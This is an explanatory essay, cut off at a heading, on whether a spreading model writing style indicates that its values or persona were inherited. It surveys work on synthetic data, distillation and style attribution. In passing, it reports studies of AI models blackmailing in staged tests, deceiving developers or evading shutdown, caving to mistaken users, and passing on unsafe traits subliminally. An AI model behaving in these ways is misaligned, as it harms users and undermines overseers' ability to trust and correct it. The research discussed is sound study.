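# Whether the Spread of a Model's Writing Style Shows That Its Values and Persona Have Been Inherited

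## The question and the argument behind it

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by predicting one token after another. Developers first trained these models on text written by people. Today they also train them on text from earlier language models, some of it collected with other web pages and some generated on request. The later model often picks up the earlier one's habits of wording, such as a favourite word, a stock way of opening an answer, or frequent bullet points. Anyone who notices this may suspect that the later model has also inherited the earlier one's preferences, judgements and way of describing itself. The question is whether the shared style is good evidence that it has.

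Surface style means the features of wording that a reader or a word-counting program can pick out, such as vocabulary, stock phrases, tone and formatting. A marker is a particular word, phrase or pattern that someone counts. Style diffusion occurs when one model's surface style reappears in models trained on text it produced. A trait is a lasting tendency in what a model prefers, judges or does, such as avoiding harm or flattering users. A persona is a pattern of traits and self-description that stays consistent across tasks. The teacher is the model that produces or scores the training data, and the student is the model that learns from it.

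Suppose a developer asks a model to write twelve thousand short stories about AI characters who behave well under pressure, and the model uses its pet phrase, "quiet resolve", in many of them. The developer trains a successor on all the stories, and users later find "quiet resolve" in the successor's tax advice. Has the successor also picked up the first model's scruples, or its unwanted habit of flattering people?

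The example resembles real practice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained models on about 12,000 synthetic stories (roughly 30 million tokens) alongside other documents about how Claude should behave. Adding the stories cut blackmail and similar misconduct in staged tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic wanted the stories to change the models' character and ran the tests to see whether they had. When nobody has run such tests and only word counts are available, it is tempting to treat style as a clue to character.

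### How one model's text reaches another

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model in the narrower sense, one that can continue any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Most of the training material is web pages, so it includes model-written text even if nobody chose to include it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share ranged from 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites to 27.5 percent on the least connected, so a developer's exposure depends a good deal on which sites it keeps. The paper concludes that earlier models increasingly shape the "conventions, style, and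 norms" of newer ones. However, it measured only exposure to model-written text, so the claim that newer models pick up norms along with style goes beyond what it measured, though it is a very easy inference to make.

Developers also use models to write pretraining text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question lists and maths problems, and released 486 billion tokens of the result. They note that an earlier project rephrased two trillion tokens. The facts in such text come from the original page and the wording comes from the model, so it can obviously pass on the model's style, but it is less obvious that it can pass on the model's opinions. The model may also be one that nobody would choose as an example of good values or character, since a generator with about one billion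 parameters, tiny by current standards, did roughly as well as much larger ones.

The stories in the running example belong to a more targeted kind of commissioned text, documents that describe how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used six models to write nearly 15 million such documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages, and pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. When documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 percent of the data, the model chose the misaligned option (the one its developers would not want, such as deceiving them or evading shutdown) in 9 percent of test questions, compared with 45 percent for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Later training stages reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Model-written text can therefore shift a model's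 traits, but this result leaves open whether those traits come from the model that wrote the text.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to sample prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A model often writes these answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude constructs many kinds of synthetic training data from the company's statement of Claude's intended character. In the last step of one such pipeline, from Kutasov and colleagues, Claude rewrote each answer to fit that statement better, and this step alone accounted for a nineteenfold drop in misconduct on their tests. Stories can also serve as fine-tuning data, with a user's request for a story as the prompt and the story as the answer to imitate.

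Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. The student model learns to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so it learns from the contrast between the two as well as from the chosen answer itself. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that earlier models supply the candidate answers or do the ranking. The developers of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, built half of its preference data by taking chosen answers from a large model and rejected answers from a small one of the same family.

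Distillation, finally, means training a student to reproduce a teacher's answers or its word probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the standard form of the second kind. At each position *t* in a text, the teacher assigns a probability *q*(*a*) to every possible next token *a*, the student assigns *π*(*a*), and training reduces the quantity

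−Σ *q*(*a*) log *π*(*a*),

summed over the whole vocabulary. With the teacher held fixed, the sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student thus learns how the teacher ranked all the words it might have used, which the finished text does not show. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. A word counter looking for the teacher's pet phrases in the training data would then be reading the student's own prose.

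### Why style makes a tempting proxy

A proxy is a measurement used in place of one that is harder to make, and word counts are among the easiest measurements to make. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied the word "wait", which many reasoning models write in their working to signal that they are about to recheck a step. The count required only sampled outputs and a list of spellings, and the same count was applied to 120 models and checkpoints.

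Measuring a single trait can take a lot of work. To measure how often a model drops a correct answer because the user objects, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked each model 1,000 factual questions and followed each question with 11 different objections, or 11,000 exchanges per model. Testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, costs even more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs across nine models cost about $40,000. Those runs tested ability, but testing whether an agent cheats when given the chance would need similar runs.

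Value tests also become less informative when a model has been trained on similar scenarios. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling their staged dilemmas, misconduct in the dilemmas fell but their held-out audits showed no improvement. Testers therefore have to keep inventing situations that the training data does not resemble. Automated grading of the answers may also be unreliable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used a model to grade a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, and acknowledge that nobody had yet compared its grades with those of human experts. Kou and colleagues compared an automated judge with human labels on a different question, whether a model had really revised its reasoning, and the judge showed the opposite trend to the humans. Because values are so hard to measure, a simple count of "quiet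 resolve" can seem more trustworthy than it is.

### The argument in premises

People who treat a spreading style as a sign of spreading values seldom spell out their reasoning. It seems to need three premises:

1. The marker rose in the later model because of the earlier model's text.
2. That text also carries the earlier model's traits.
3. Training on the text gives the later model both the marker and the traits, in related amounts.
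4. So the marker's rise indicates inherited traits.

If any premise fails, the conclusion is unsupported, but it could still be true. The successor may well have inherited the first model's scruples even if the phrase "quiet resolve" came from somewhere else, but the phrase would then not be evidence that it had.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, and it fails when something other than the teacher's text made the marker more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples containing the creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Inherited text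 therefore did not start the rise, but it was probably part of the reason it continued.

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit another cause for a habit that came from text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct final answers, had been credited with teaching models to write "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained this way from base models that lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used "wait". Of 14 models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning from a base without the word, 13 began using it, which favours text as the source. Still, a marker that came from text can become more frequent for other reasons. Where a model already used "wait", reinforcement learning could increase its use, in OLMo 3 from about 5 to nearly 13 uses per thousand tokens.

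Some stylistic markers are common to many models. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models and found that seven of them overused "delve into" by more than 1,000 percent. A student model that starts using the phrase could have picked it up from a source other than its teacher. In the running example, training a twin of the successor on the same plots, retold by a different model, would settle premise 1. If the twin also writes "quiet resolve", the phrase did not come from the first model's prose.

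Premise 2 can fail even when the marker's origin is certain, because a student can learn traits from a story's characters rather than its author. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), experimenters had a model write 6,000 stories in which a helpful human character advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. After fine-tuning on all the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In another experiment, a character's body language hinted at a dislike of spreadsheets while the character kept giving good advice about them, and the student became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The experimenters had told the writing model to give the characters these traits. If the student had also picked up that model's favourite phrases, an observer might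 have concluded without evidence that the writing model itself had a spiteful streak.

The model that writes the training text may still matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh filled the same document template with text from three models and trained a student on each version. The students scored 46.7, 37.3 and 38.4 percent on their compassion test. Something about the writer affected the students, but it need not have been the writer's own compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that one model simply produced better training text, and each score comes from a single training run. Reading the corpus and finding nothing objectionable would not settle the matter either, because a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

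Premise 3 is the most demanding, because it requires the successor to take up both the style and the values, and more of one to go with more of the other. Otherwise a tenfold rise in "quiet resolve" is no better evidence about the successor's values than a small rise. But how much of a trait a student takes from a given body of text depends heavily on how the developer uses the text. In the OLMo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues, preference training raised the rate at which the model caved in to mistaken users from 12 to 32 percent, although no example in the data showed such caving in. Plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers produced less than half of that increase. In the part of the data that came from one large and one small model, the rate was 35 percent with the original labels and 0.6 percent when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers counted as the better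 ones. Both training sets contained the same sentences, so a count of markers in the data would have been identical for both.

Style and traits can also diverge over time. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a model trained on compassionate documents started far ahead of one trained on compassionate question-and-answer pairs, but the two were level after 5,000 samples of ordinary fine-tuning. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output, starting from seven traits that ranged from superstitious optimism to misanthropy. Under fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded, and in the version with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified them. Amplification was common under preference training that continued from the previous model's weights. To track the first model's traits, "quiet resolve" would have to become more or less frequent as those traits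 grew or faded. Some markers may do this, but it would be a coincidence if they were the ones readers notice.

### Four outcomes and two rates

For a given teacher, student, trait and marker, there are four possible outcomes, since the marker may or may not have risen and the student may or may not have inherited the trait.

| | Trait inherited | Trait not inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Marker rose | Style and trait: a hit | Style only: a false alarm |
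| Marker did not rise | Trait only: a miss | Neither: a correct silence |

A false alarm is thus a style signal with no inherited trait behind it, and a miss is an inherited trait that no style signal announced. Over many such cases, two rates describe how good the marker is:

sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms)

Sensitivity is the share of real inheritances that the marker detects, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Quoting only one of them is nearly useless, because a rule that flags every student has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

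In the web study, one detector had a sensitivity of 0.151 on text in languages other than English, meaning that it missed about 85 of every 100 AI-written samples, and Visokay and colleagues did not use it there. They measured how often their detectors raised false alarms by running them on pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. A style marker needs to be tested in the same way, on student models for which someone has established by other means whether they inherited the teacher's values and persona.

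Kou and colleagues did something like this for "wait" and similar words. They gave a model a partly worked solution, in one version correct and in another with an arithmetic error planted in it, and recorded whether a word of this kind appeared within two sentences. From the hit rate HR and the false-alarm rate FA (which is 1 minus specificity) they computed two standard quantities of signal detection theory:

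*d′* = *z*(HR) − *z*(FA)

*c* = −½ [*z*(HR) + *z*(FA)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. The first quantity measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and the second measures the overall bias against using it. Reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 raised the first and lowered the second. Either change could make the word more frequent, so a count of the word alone can't distinguish them.

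*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents whose teachers had an unsafe trait and wrote very terse plans, roughly 9 to 14 words long compared with about 65 for the base model. Control teachers without the trait wrote equally terse plans, and their students stayed near the baseline on the trait. Both groups of students probably copied the terse style. If so, a test that treated terse plans as a sign of inheritance would flag every student that inherited the trait, but it would also flag the control students, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups.

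The table's columns are harder to fill in than its rows. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of students, each of which learned from the one before. The trait dropped sharply at the first step and then declined slowly, and a student could have the trait without showing it in its behaviour outside the context of its training. Anyone who relied on a behavioural test in the wrong context would have recorded such a student as "not inherited" and counted the marker's absence as a correct result.

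### Three uses of a style signal

People want different things from a marker, and a marker that serves one purpose can be worthless for another.

The most modest use is to find out where training data came from. A company might want to know whether a competitor trained on its model's output. This requires only premise 1 and does not depend on the traits. The marker must be unique to one teacher, and there is good reason to think such markers exist. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each model has something like a personal idiom, visible in its contractions, range of vocabulary and use of common function words. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) counts inherited vocabulary habits among the signs that one agent learned from another. Phrases vary a lot in their strength as markers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found a particular style of step heading in all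 200 answers it checked from one Llama model, whereas "Let's solve this step by step" appeared in a third of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A customised prompt can suppress such habits in the training text, so their absence proves little about the source.

A second use of a marker is as a warning that prompts further tests. The developer in the running example sees "quiet resolve" becoming more frequent and spends a week checking the successor for flattery. A false alarm wastes only that week, so moderate specificity may be tolerable. At a minimum, the marker must rise more often in students that inherited the trait than in students that did not, which means sensitivity must exceed 1 minus specificity. Otherwise, the developer would do as well to pick models for testing at random. Whether a marker that meets this requirement is worth acting on also depends on how common inheritance is. A warning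 can be useful even if premise 1 fails. If some reward makes both a phrase and a trait more common, a rise in the phrase is still a reason to test the model, though it isn't evidence of inheritance.

Checking for the teacher's phrases has to be far more reliable when it is used as an all-clear. In that case, a developer who finds none of the phrases concludes that nothing else was passed on either, and skips the tests. Each time the check misses an inherited trait, the developer releases a model with a trait that nobody looked for, so the check needs near-perfect sensitivity for every trait that matters. The phrases are also easy to remove. After OpenAI found the source of its models' goblin references, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered out training examples containing creature words, which was a sensible repair for a verbal tic. If a developer filtered "quiet resolve"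 out of twelve thousand stories in the same way, the successor would never use the phrase, but the developer would know no more than before about what else the stories had taught it.

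## Surface style and what a match between two models shows

To show that a successor writes like its predecessor, researchers have to measure how each one writes. Their methods range from counting single words to training a program to recognise the author, and each measures something slightly different. All of them can show a resemblance between two models even when neither learned from the other.

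### Counting words against a baseline

A word that a model uses often isn't necessarily a quirk. Tax advice, for example, is full of "deduction" whoever writes it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing the model's text with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience. "Quiet resolve" in the twelve thousand stories should therefore be compared with short fiction by people, where the phrase may not be very rare. In the successor's tax advice, the phrase should be compared with tax advice by people, where it is surely rare.

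Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, builds the comparison into the design. Juzek took news sentences from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, cut each one near the middle, and had GPT-4.1-mini continue from the first half. The human journalist's own second half serves as the baseline, so the topic, genre and opening words are the same on both sides. Juzek then counted how many of 100,000 English continuations contained a given word within a window of 12 tokens. "Emphasize", in any of its forms, appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. Adding a half to each count, and one to the total, avoids dividing by zero when people never used a word:

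model: 5,180.5 ÷ 100,001 ≈ 0.0518

human: 16.5 ÷ 100,001 ≈ 0.000165

ratio: 0.0518 ÷ 0.000165 ≈ 314, with a natural logarithm of about 5.75

The model used the word about 314 times as often as the journalists did. Ratios like this are unstable for rare words. "Additionally" tops Juzek's English list, with 421 continuations from the model and none from people, which gives a ratio of 843. If one journalist had used it once, the ratio would have been 281. The difference between the two rates is more stable. It is about 5 percentage points for "emphasize" and less than half a point for "additionally". Anyone who reports that a marker rose tenfold should therefore also report how many times it occurred.

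A human baseline shows which words a model uses more often than people do. To argue that a student got a word from its teacher, one needs evidence that the teacher uses the word more often than other models do. A word like "emphasize" may not meet that condition, even if the teacher uses it far more often than people do.

Some features of style are hard to count. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked experts what makes text read as "slop", the popular name for low-quality AI writing, and then looked for a way to measure each feature. Programs can measure repetition, recurring sentence patterns, text length and vocabulary difficulty, but people still have to judge coherence. When three professional editors judged whether whole texts were slop, their agreement was close to chance (Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement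 and 1 is perfect agreement), although they often highlighted the same passages. They also agreed poorly about problems of tone. Judging slop means judging quality, and readers may be better at noticing that two models sound alike, but an impression of similar tone is still weaker evidence than a count.

### Recognising the author

Another approach is to let a program find the distinguishing features. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

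To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
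| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words still identified the source model with 85.5 percent accuracy. The terms it weighted most heavily form a profile of each model's characteristic phrases. ChatGPT's included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude's included "according to" and "based on". One can compare models by how much these profiles overlap.

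The result for Chinese is more surprising, because translation removes every English phrase. Sun and colleagues conclude that part of a model's signature lies in meaning. Translation may preserve the layout and the order of points, so some of the 91.8 percent accuracy could still come from form. A one-paragraph summary removes most of that form, and accuracy is still 58.1 percent, far above chance, so the models probably do differ in what they choose to include. Those choices go beyond surface style and are a little closer to judgement than frequent use of "certainly" is. But when Sun and colleagues had a model describe the differences, it listed things like ChatGPT giving more background and Claude keeping to essentials. A student model could learn to give more background without learning anything about when to deceive a user.

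In the same paper, Sun and colleagues show that style can spread from one model to another. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers from a Llama model and another copy on answers from a Gemma model, using the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9 percent of the time. The copies differed only in their teacher, so the teacher's text must have caused the difference.

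### Family trees

If models inherit habits from one another, it should be possible to draw their family tree. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They gave each model 128 short openings, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared only the first few characters. If *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the share of the first model's continuations of opening *g* that begin with *a*, and *P*₂(*a*|*g*) is the same share for the second model, their similarity is

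*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) ÷ √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

with each sum taken over all openings and continuations. *S* is 1 when the two models continue every opening in the same proportions and 0 when they never produce the same continuation. The distance between them is −log *S*, and a standard algorithm turns a table of distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it grouped most of them into their known families. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed their ancestry, the tree was entirely correct when the openings came from mathematical text. When the openings came from computer code, the branches were correct but the algorithm misplaced the root. The method also places every model at the tip of a branch, even those that are ancestors of others. The tree is therefore a better guide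 to how close two models are than to which came first.

The distances also predicted models' scores on standard tests of ability. Across six tests, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, even though the researchers fitted each model's prediction without using any model from its family. Similarity of output can therefore reveal something about a model beyond its wording, and it might reveal values as well as ability. However, the openings came from mathematics and code, where the next few characters may depend directly on what the model knows. Nobody has shown that they depend in the same way on its values, and Yax and colleagues did not test for that.

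### Grammar inherited from a teacher

A released model has usually been trained further since it learned from its teacher, which might have erased the teacher's style. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested whether the teacher is still recognisable. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags. Qwen-3-8B often writes "let me try" or "let me start", which both become verb, pronoun, verb. SCOUT averages the counts over many prompts to build a profile of each candidate teacher, and discards the patterns that all candidates use at similar rates.

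The comparison then corrects for how similar the candidates are to each other. Let *δᵢ*(*S*,*T*) be the distance between student *S*'s answer to prompt *i* and the profile of teacher *T*. Let *μᵢ*(*T*) be the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and *σ*(*T*) the spread of those distances. The score is

*Z*(*S*,*T*) = average over prompts of [*δᵢ*(*S*,*T*) − *μᵢ*(*T*)] ÷ *σ*(*T*).

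SCOUT identifies the candidate with the lowest score as the likely teacher, but gives no verdict if the second-lowest score is too close. A low score means the student is closer to that candidate than other models are, and this comparison with other models is the kind of baseline needed to support a claim of inheritance.

Jang and colleagues applied SCOUT to twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained all twelve further, ten of them without any more of R1's text. Given ten candidate teachers, SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve on each of four sets of prompts, and it did not pick R1 for the two models from before the distillation. In a controlled test, it identified the teacher for 18 of 19 small students in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation. When the researchers took the true teacher off the list, it never named a wrong one. SCOUT is impressive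 at tracing where training data came from, but it is much less precise when the list contains close relatives of the teacher.

The signature did not survive fine-tuning on a different teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues gave students of one teacher a second round of training on 800 answers from another. A quarter of the way through that round, SCOUT attributed all 36 students to the new teacher. In a similar experiment with 18 students, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates at the end of the round. SCOUT then ranked the old teacher first for six students, the number expected from choosing at random among the three remaining candidates.

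If a trait fades more slowly than grammar does, a student could write like its second teacher and still have a preference it acquired from its first. An observer who used style as a proxy would then test the student for the second teacher's traits and could miss that preference. Jang and colleagues tracked the students' accuracy in mathematics through the switch but did not measure values, so how often this happens is unknown.

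They also proved a limit on any method that sees only a model's answers. Suppose that a model has one of two possible training histories, each equally likely beforehand. An auditor's chance of identifying the right one is at most

(1 + *TV*) ÷ 2,

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two histories lead to the same distribution of answers and 1 if the answers never overlap. When *TV* is 0, the auditor can do no better than toss a coin. The limit applies to whatever prompts the auditor uses, so two histories that look identical in tax advice might still be distinguishable when the user is angry or the model has a chance to cheat.

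### The style that post-training adds

Many people feel they can recognise "AI writing" whichever company's model produced it. Most of that style seems to come from post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and the assistants made from them continue human-written openings in five genres, including news and college essays, at about the same length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2 percent of the base models'. For GPTZero, another detector, the figures were 84.5 and 2.9 percent. Since models wrote both sets of continuations, the detectors were responding mainly to something that post-training had added.

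Part of this gap is an artefact, because the assistants received prompts in a chat format and the base models received plain text. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same plain prompts, the assistants' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than the base models'.

They then looked for the style inside the models. As a model writes, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Anand and colleagues averaged these points for an assistant and for its base model, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction *v* pointing from the base model towards the assistant. While the assistant wrote, they removed that direction from its activations *x*:

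*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*) *v*.

The method, called PASTA, needed only 25 sample texts per model to estimate the direction, plus a search for the layer whose direction lowered Pangram's detection rate the most. Removing the direction lowered the share of flagged text by 73 to 98 percentage points in 7 of 11 assistants, and by 36 points in an eighth. Removing random directions, which was tested in four of the models, never lowered it by more than 1.6 points. In two other assistants, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, removing the estimated direction lowered the share by 6 points or less, so AI style does not always lie along a single direction.

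Post-training also shapes much of an assistant's conduct, such as what it refuses and how it treats a mistaken user. The style and the conduct may therefore share this direction, which would support using style as a proxy. PASTA doesn't establish whether they do. The direction is the average of every difference between the assistant and its base model, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that it is not purely stylistic, since the altered text was also somewhat less fluent and relevant. But they didn't check whether the altered assistants flattered users more or refused harmful requests less. That check would be well worth running, because if flattery stayed the same while the style disappeared, style would be separable from at least that trait inside the model.

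### The goblins

The use of "goblin" by OpenAI's models is the best-documented case of a verbal habit spreading beyond the persona that produced it. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for the word to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but neither increase looked alarming at the time.

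Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke them down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5).

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins. To explain the rest, OpenAI took answers from reinforcement learning that contained creature words and compared them with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

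Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, as creature words became more common in answers given with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. Answers produced in training then went into the fine-tuning data for later models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI identified "goblin," "gremlin," "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

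OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and similar creatures dropped. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding app included an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This instruction addressed only the model's wording.

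A persona's vocabulary spread to answers given outside that persona, and then to a model that didn't offer the persona. The evidence for the causes is good but incomplete. OpenAI inferred the spread outside the Nerdy setting from two rates rising together. It did not report a comparison run without the reward or a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the creature examples.

It is unknown what else spread with the goblins. The Nerdy instructions went beyond vocabulary and described something close to a set of traits, calling for a mentor who is passionate about truth and critical thinking and uses humour to undercut pretension. OpenAI's published figures count only words, so they do not show whether GPT-5.5 was also more irreverent, or more willing to challenge a user's reasoning, than it would otherwise have been. Early complaints about overfamiliarity suggest that GPT-5.1's manner changed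 along with its vocabulary, but complaints are not a measurement, and the change in manner could have had a separate cause.

### Other reasons for a match

The Qwen students show that an earlier model's text can change a later model's style, as premise 1 requires. Outside such experiments, an observer who finds that two models write alike must rule out several other explanations.

Two models may match because they learned from the same source. In Yax and colleagues' tree, the OPT and Pythia models sit close to one of the Falcon models. Different organisations built them, but each had trained on its own version of Common Crawl. Sun and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected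 from guessing. Neither model had trained on the other's output, so an observer who assumed that one had would look for the source of inherited traits in the wrong place.

A classifier can also report a match because it has no better option. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set and then had the classifier attribute Grok's answers to one of the five remaining models, it chose ChatGPT for 82.8 percent of them. Grok's training data may have included some ChatGPT output, but the result shows only that ChatGPT was the nearest of the five. In the same test, the classifier assigned 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's own answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text, which is not good evidence that ChatGPT was trained on Phi-4's output. SCOUT's option of giving no verdict is an improvement, but Jang and colleagues still warn that unusual closeness doesn't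 by itself establish distillation.

Similar post-training could well make assistants sound alike even if none of them trained on another's text, because developers reward similar things, such as polish, clear structure and a helpful tone. Pangram flagged as AI-written at least 95 percent of the output of every assistant in the PASTA experiments, including models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. These assistants may also have trained on each other's text, directly or through the web, and Anand and colleagues could not separate these causes. A match in the common AI style is therefore very weak evidence that one assistant descends from another.

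People are another possible source, because they may be picking up AI vocabulary themselves. Juzek tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language through real news text. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their combined frequency rose in 26 of 34 languages, by 15.1 percent on average across all 34, while the frequency of comparison words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5 percent. Models may have written some of the later articles, and the counts can't separate those from articles by journalists whose habits had changed. Either way, these words would appear more often in training data drawn from recent news than from older news. But a 15 percent rise could explain only a slight drift in a student's vocabulary, and hardly a jump from almost never using a word to using it constantly.

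Markers also go out of date. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, compared the frequency of each word in scientific abstracts and titles after 2021 with a linear trend fitted to 2015 to 2021. "Together" fell well below its trend and then rose rapidly, probably because older and newer models differ in how much they use it. "Via" and "beyond" became unusually common in titles from 2025. "Delve" and "intricate", once the best-known signs of ChatGPT, have largely disappeared from the output of newer models.

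Geng and colleagues also found that models are hard to tell apart when they polish someone else's text. A classifier choosing among four model families identified the source of a rewritten abstract only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for Sun and colleagues' five chatbots answering freely. Much of that difference probably comes from the task, since editing leaves less room for a model's own habits than free writing does. But Geng and colleagues found newer models harder to distinguish than older ones, and suggest that models may be growing more alike. If they are, a model's style will match more possible teachers than it used to.

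A developer who searched a new model's output for "delve" today would probably find very little, whichever model had written its training data. A useful list of markers has to come from the version of the teacher that wrote the training data, doing the same kind of task, and it should exclude phrases that other current models also use. "Quiet resolve" might qualify if those other models don't use it.

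## What counts as inheriting a value or a persona

Suppose the developer has shown that the successor got "quiet resolve" from the first model's stories. Whether it also inherited the first model's scruples depends on what "inherited" means. People use the word for at least four findings: that the successor sounds like the first model, that it describes itself in the same terms, that it makes the same choices in situations the stories never covered, and that its internal activations resemble the first model's.

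A student model inherits its teacher's values when it chooses as the teacher would in new situations. To inherit a persona, it must also describe itself as the teacher does, because a persona includes self-description. Sounding like the teacher is not enough for either, and a similar internal state matters only if it would change what the student does under conditions that could occur. As with style, a resemblance counts as inheritance only if the student is closer to its teacher than a comparable student of another teacher would be.

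### Sounding alike

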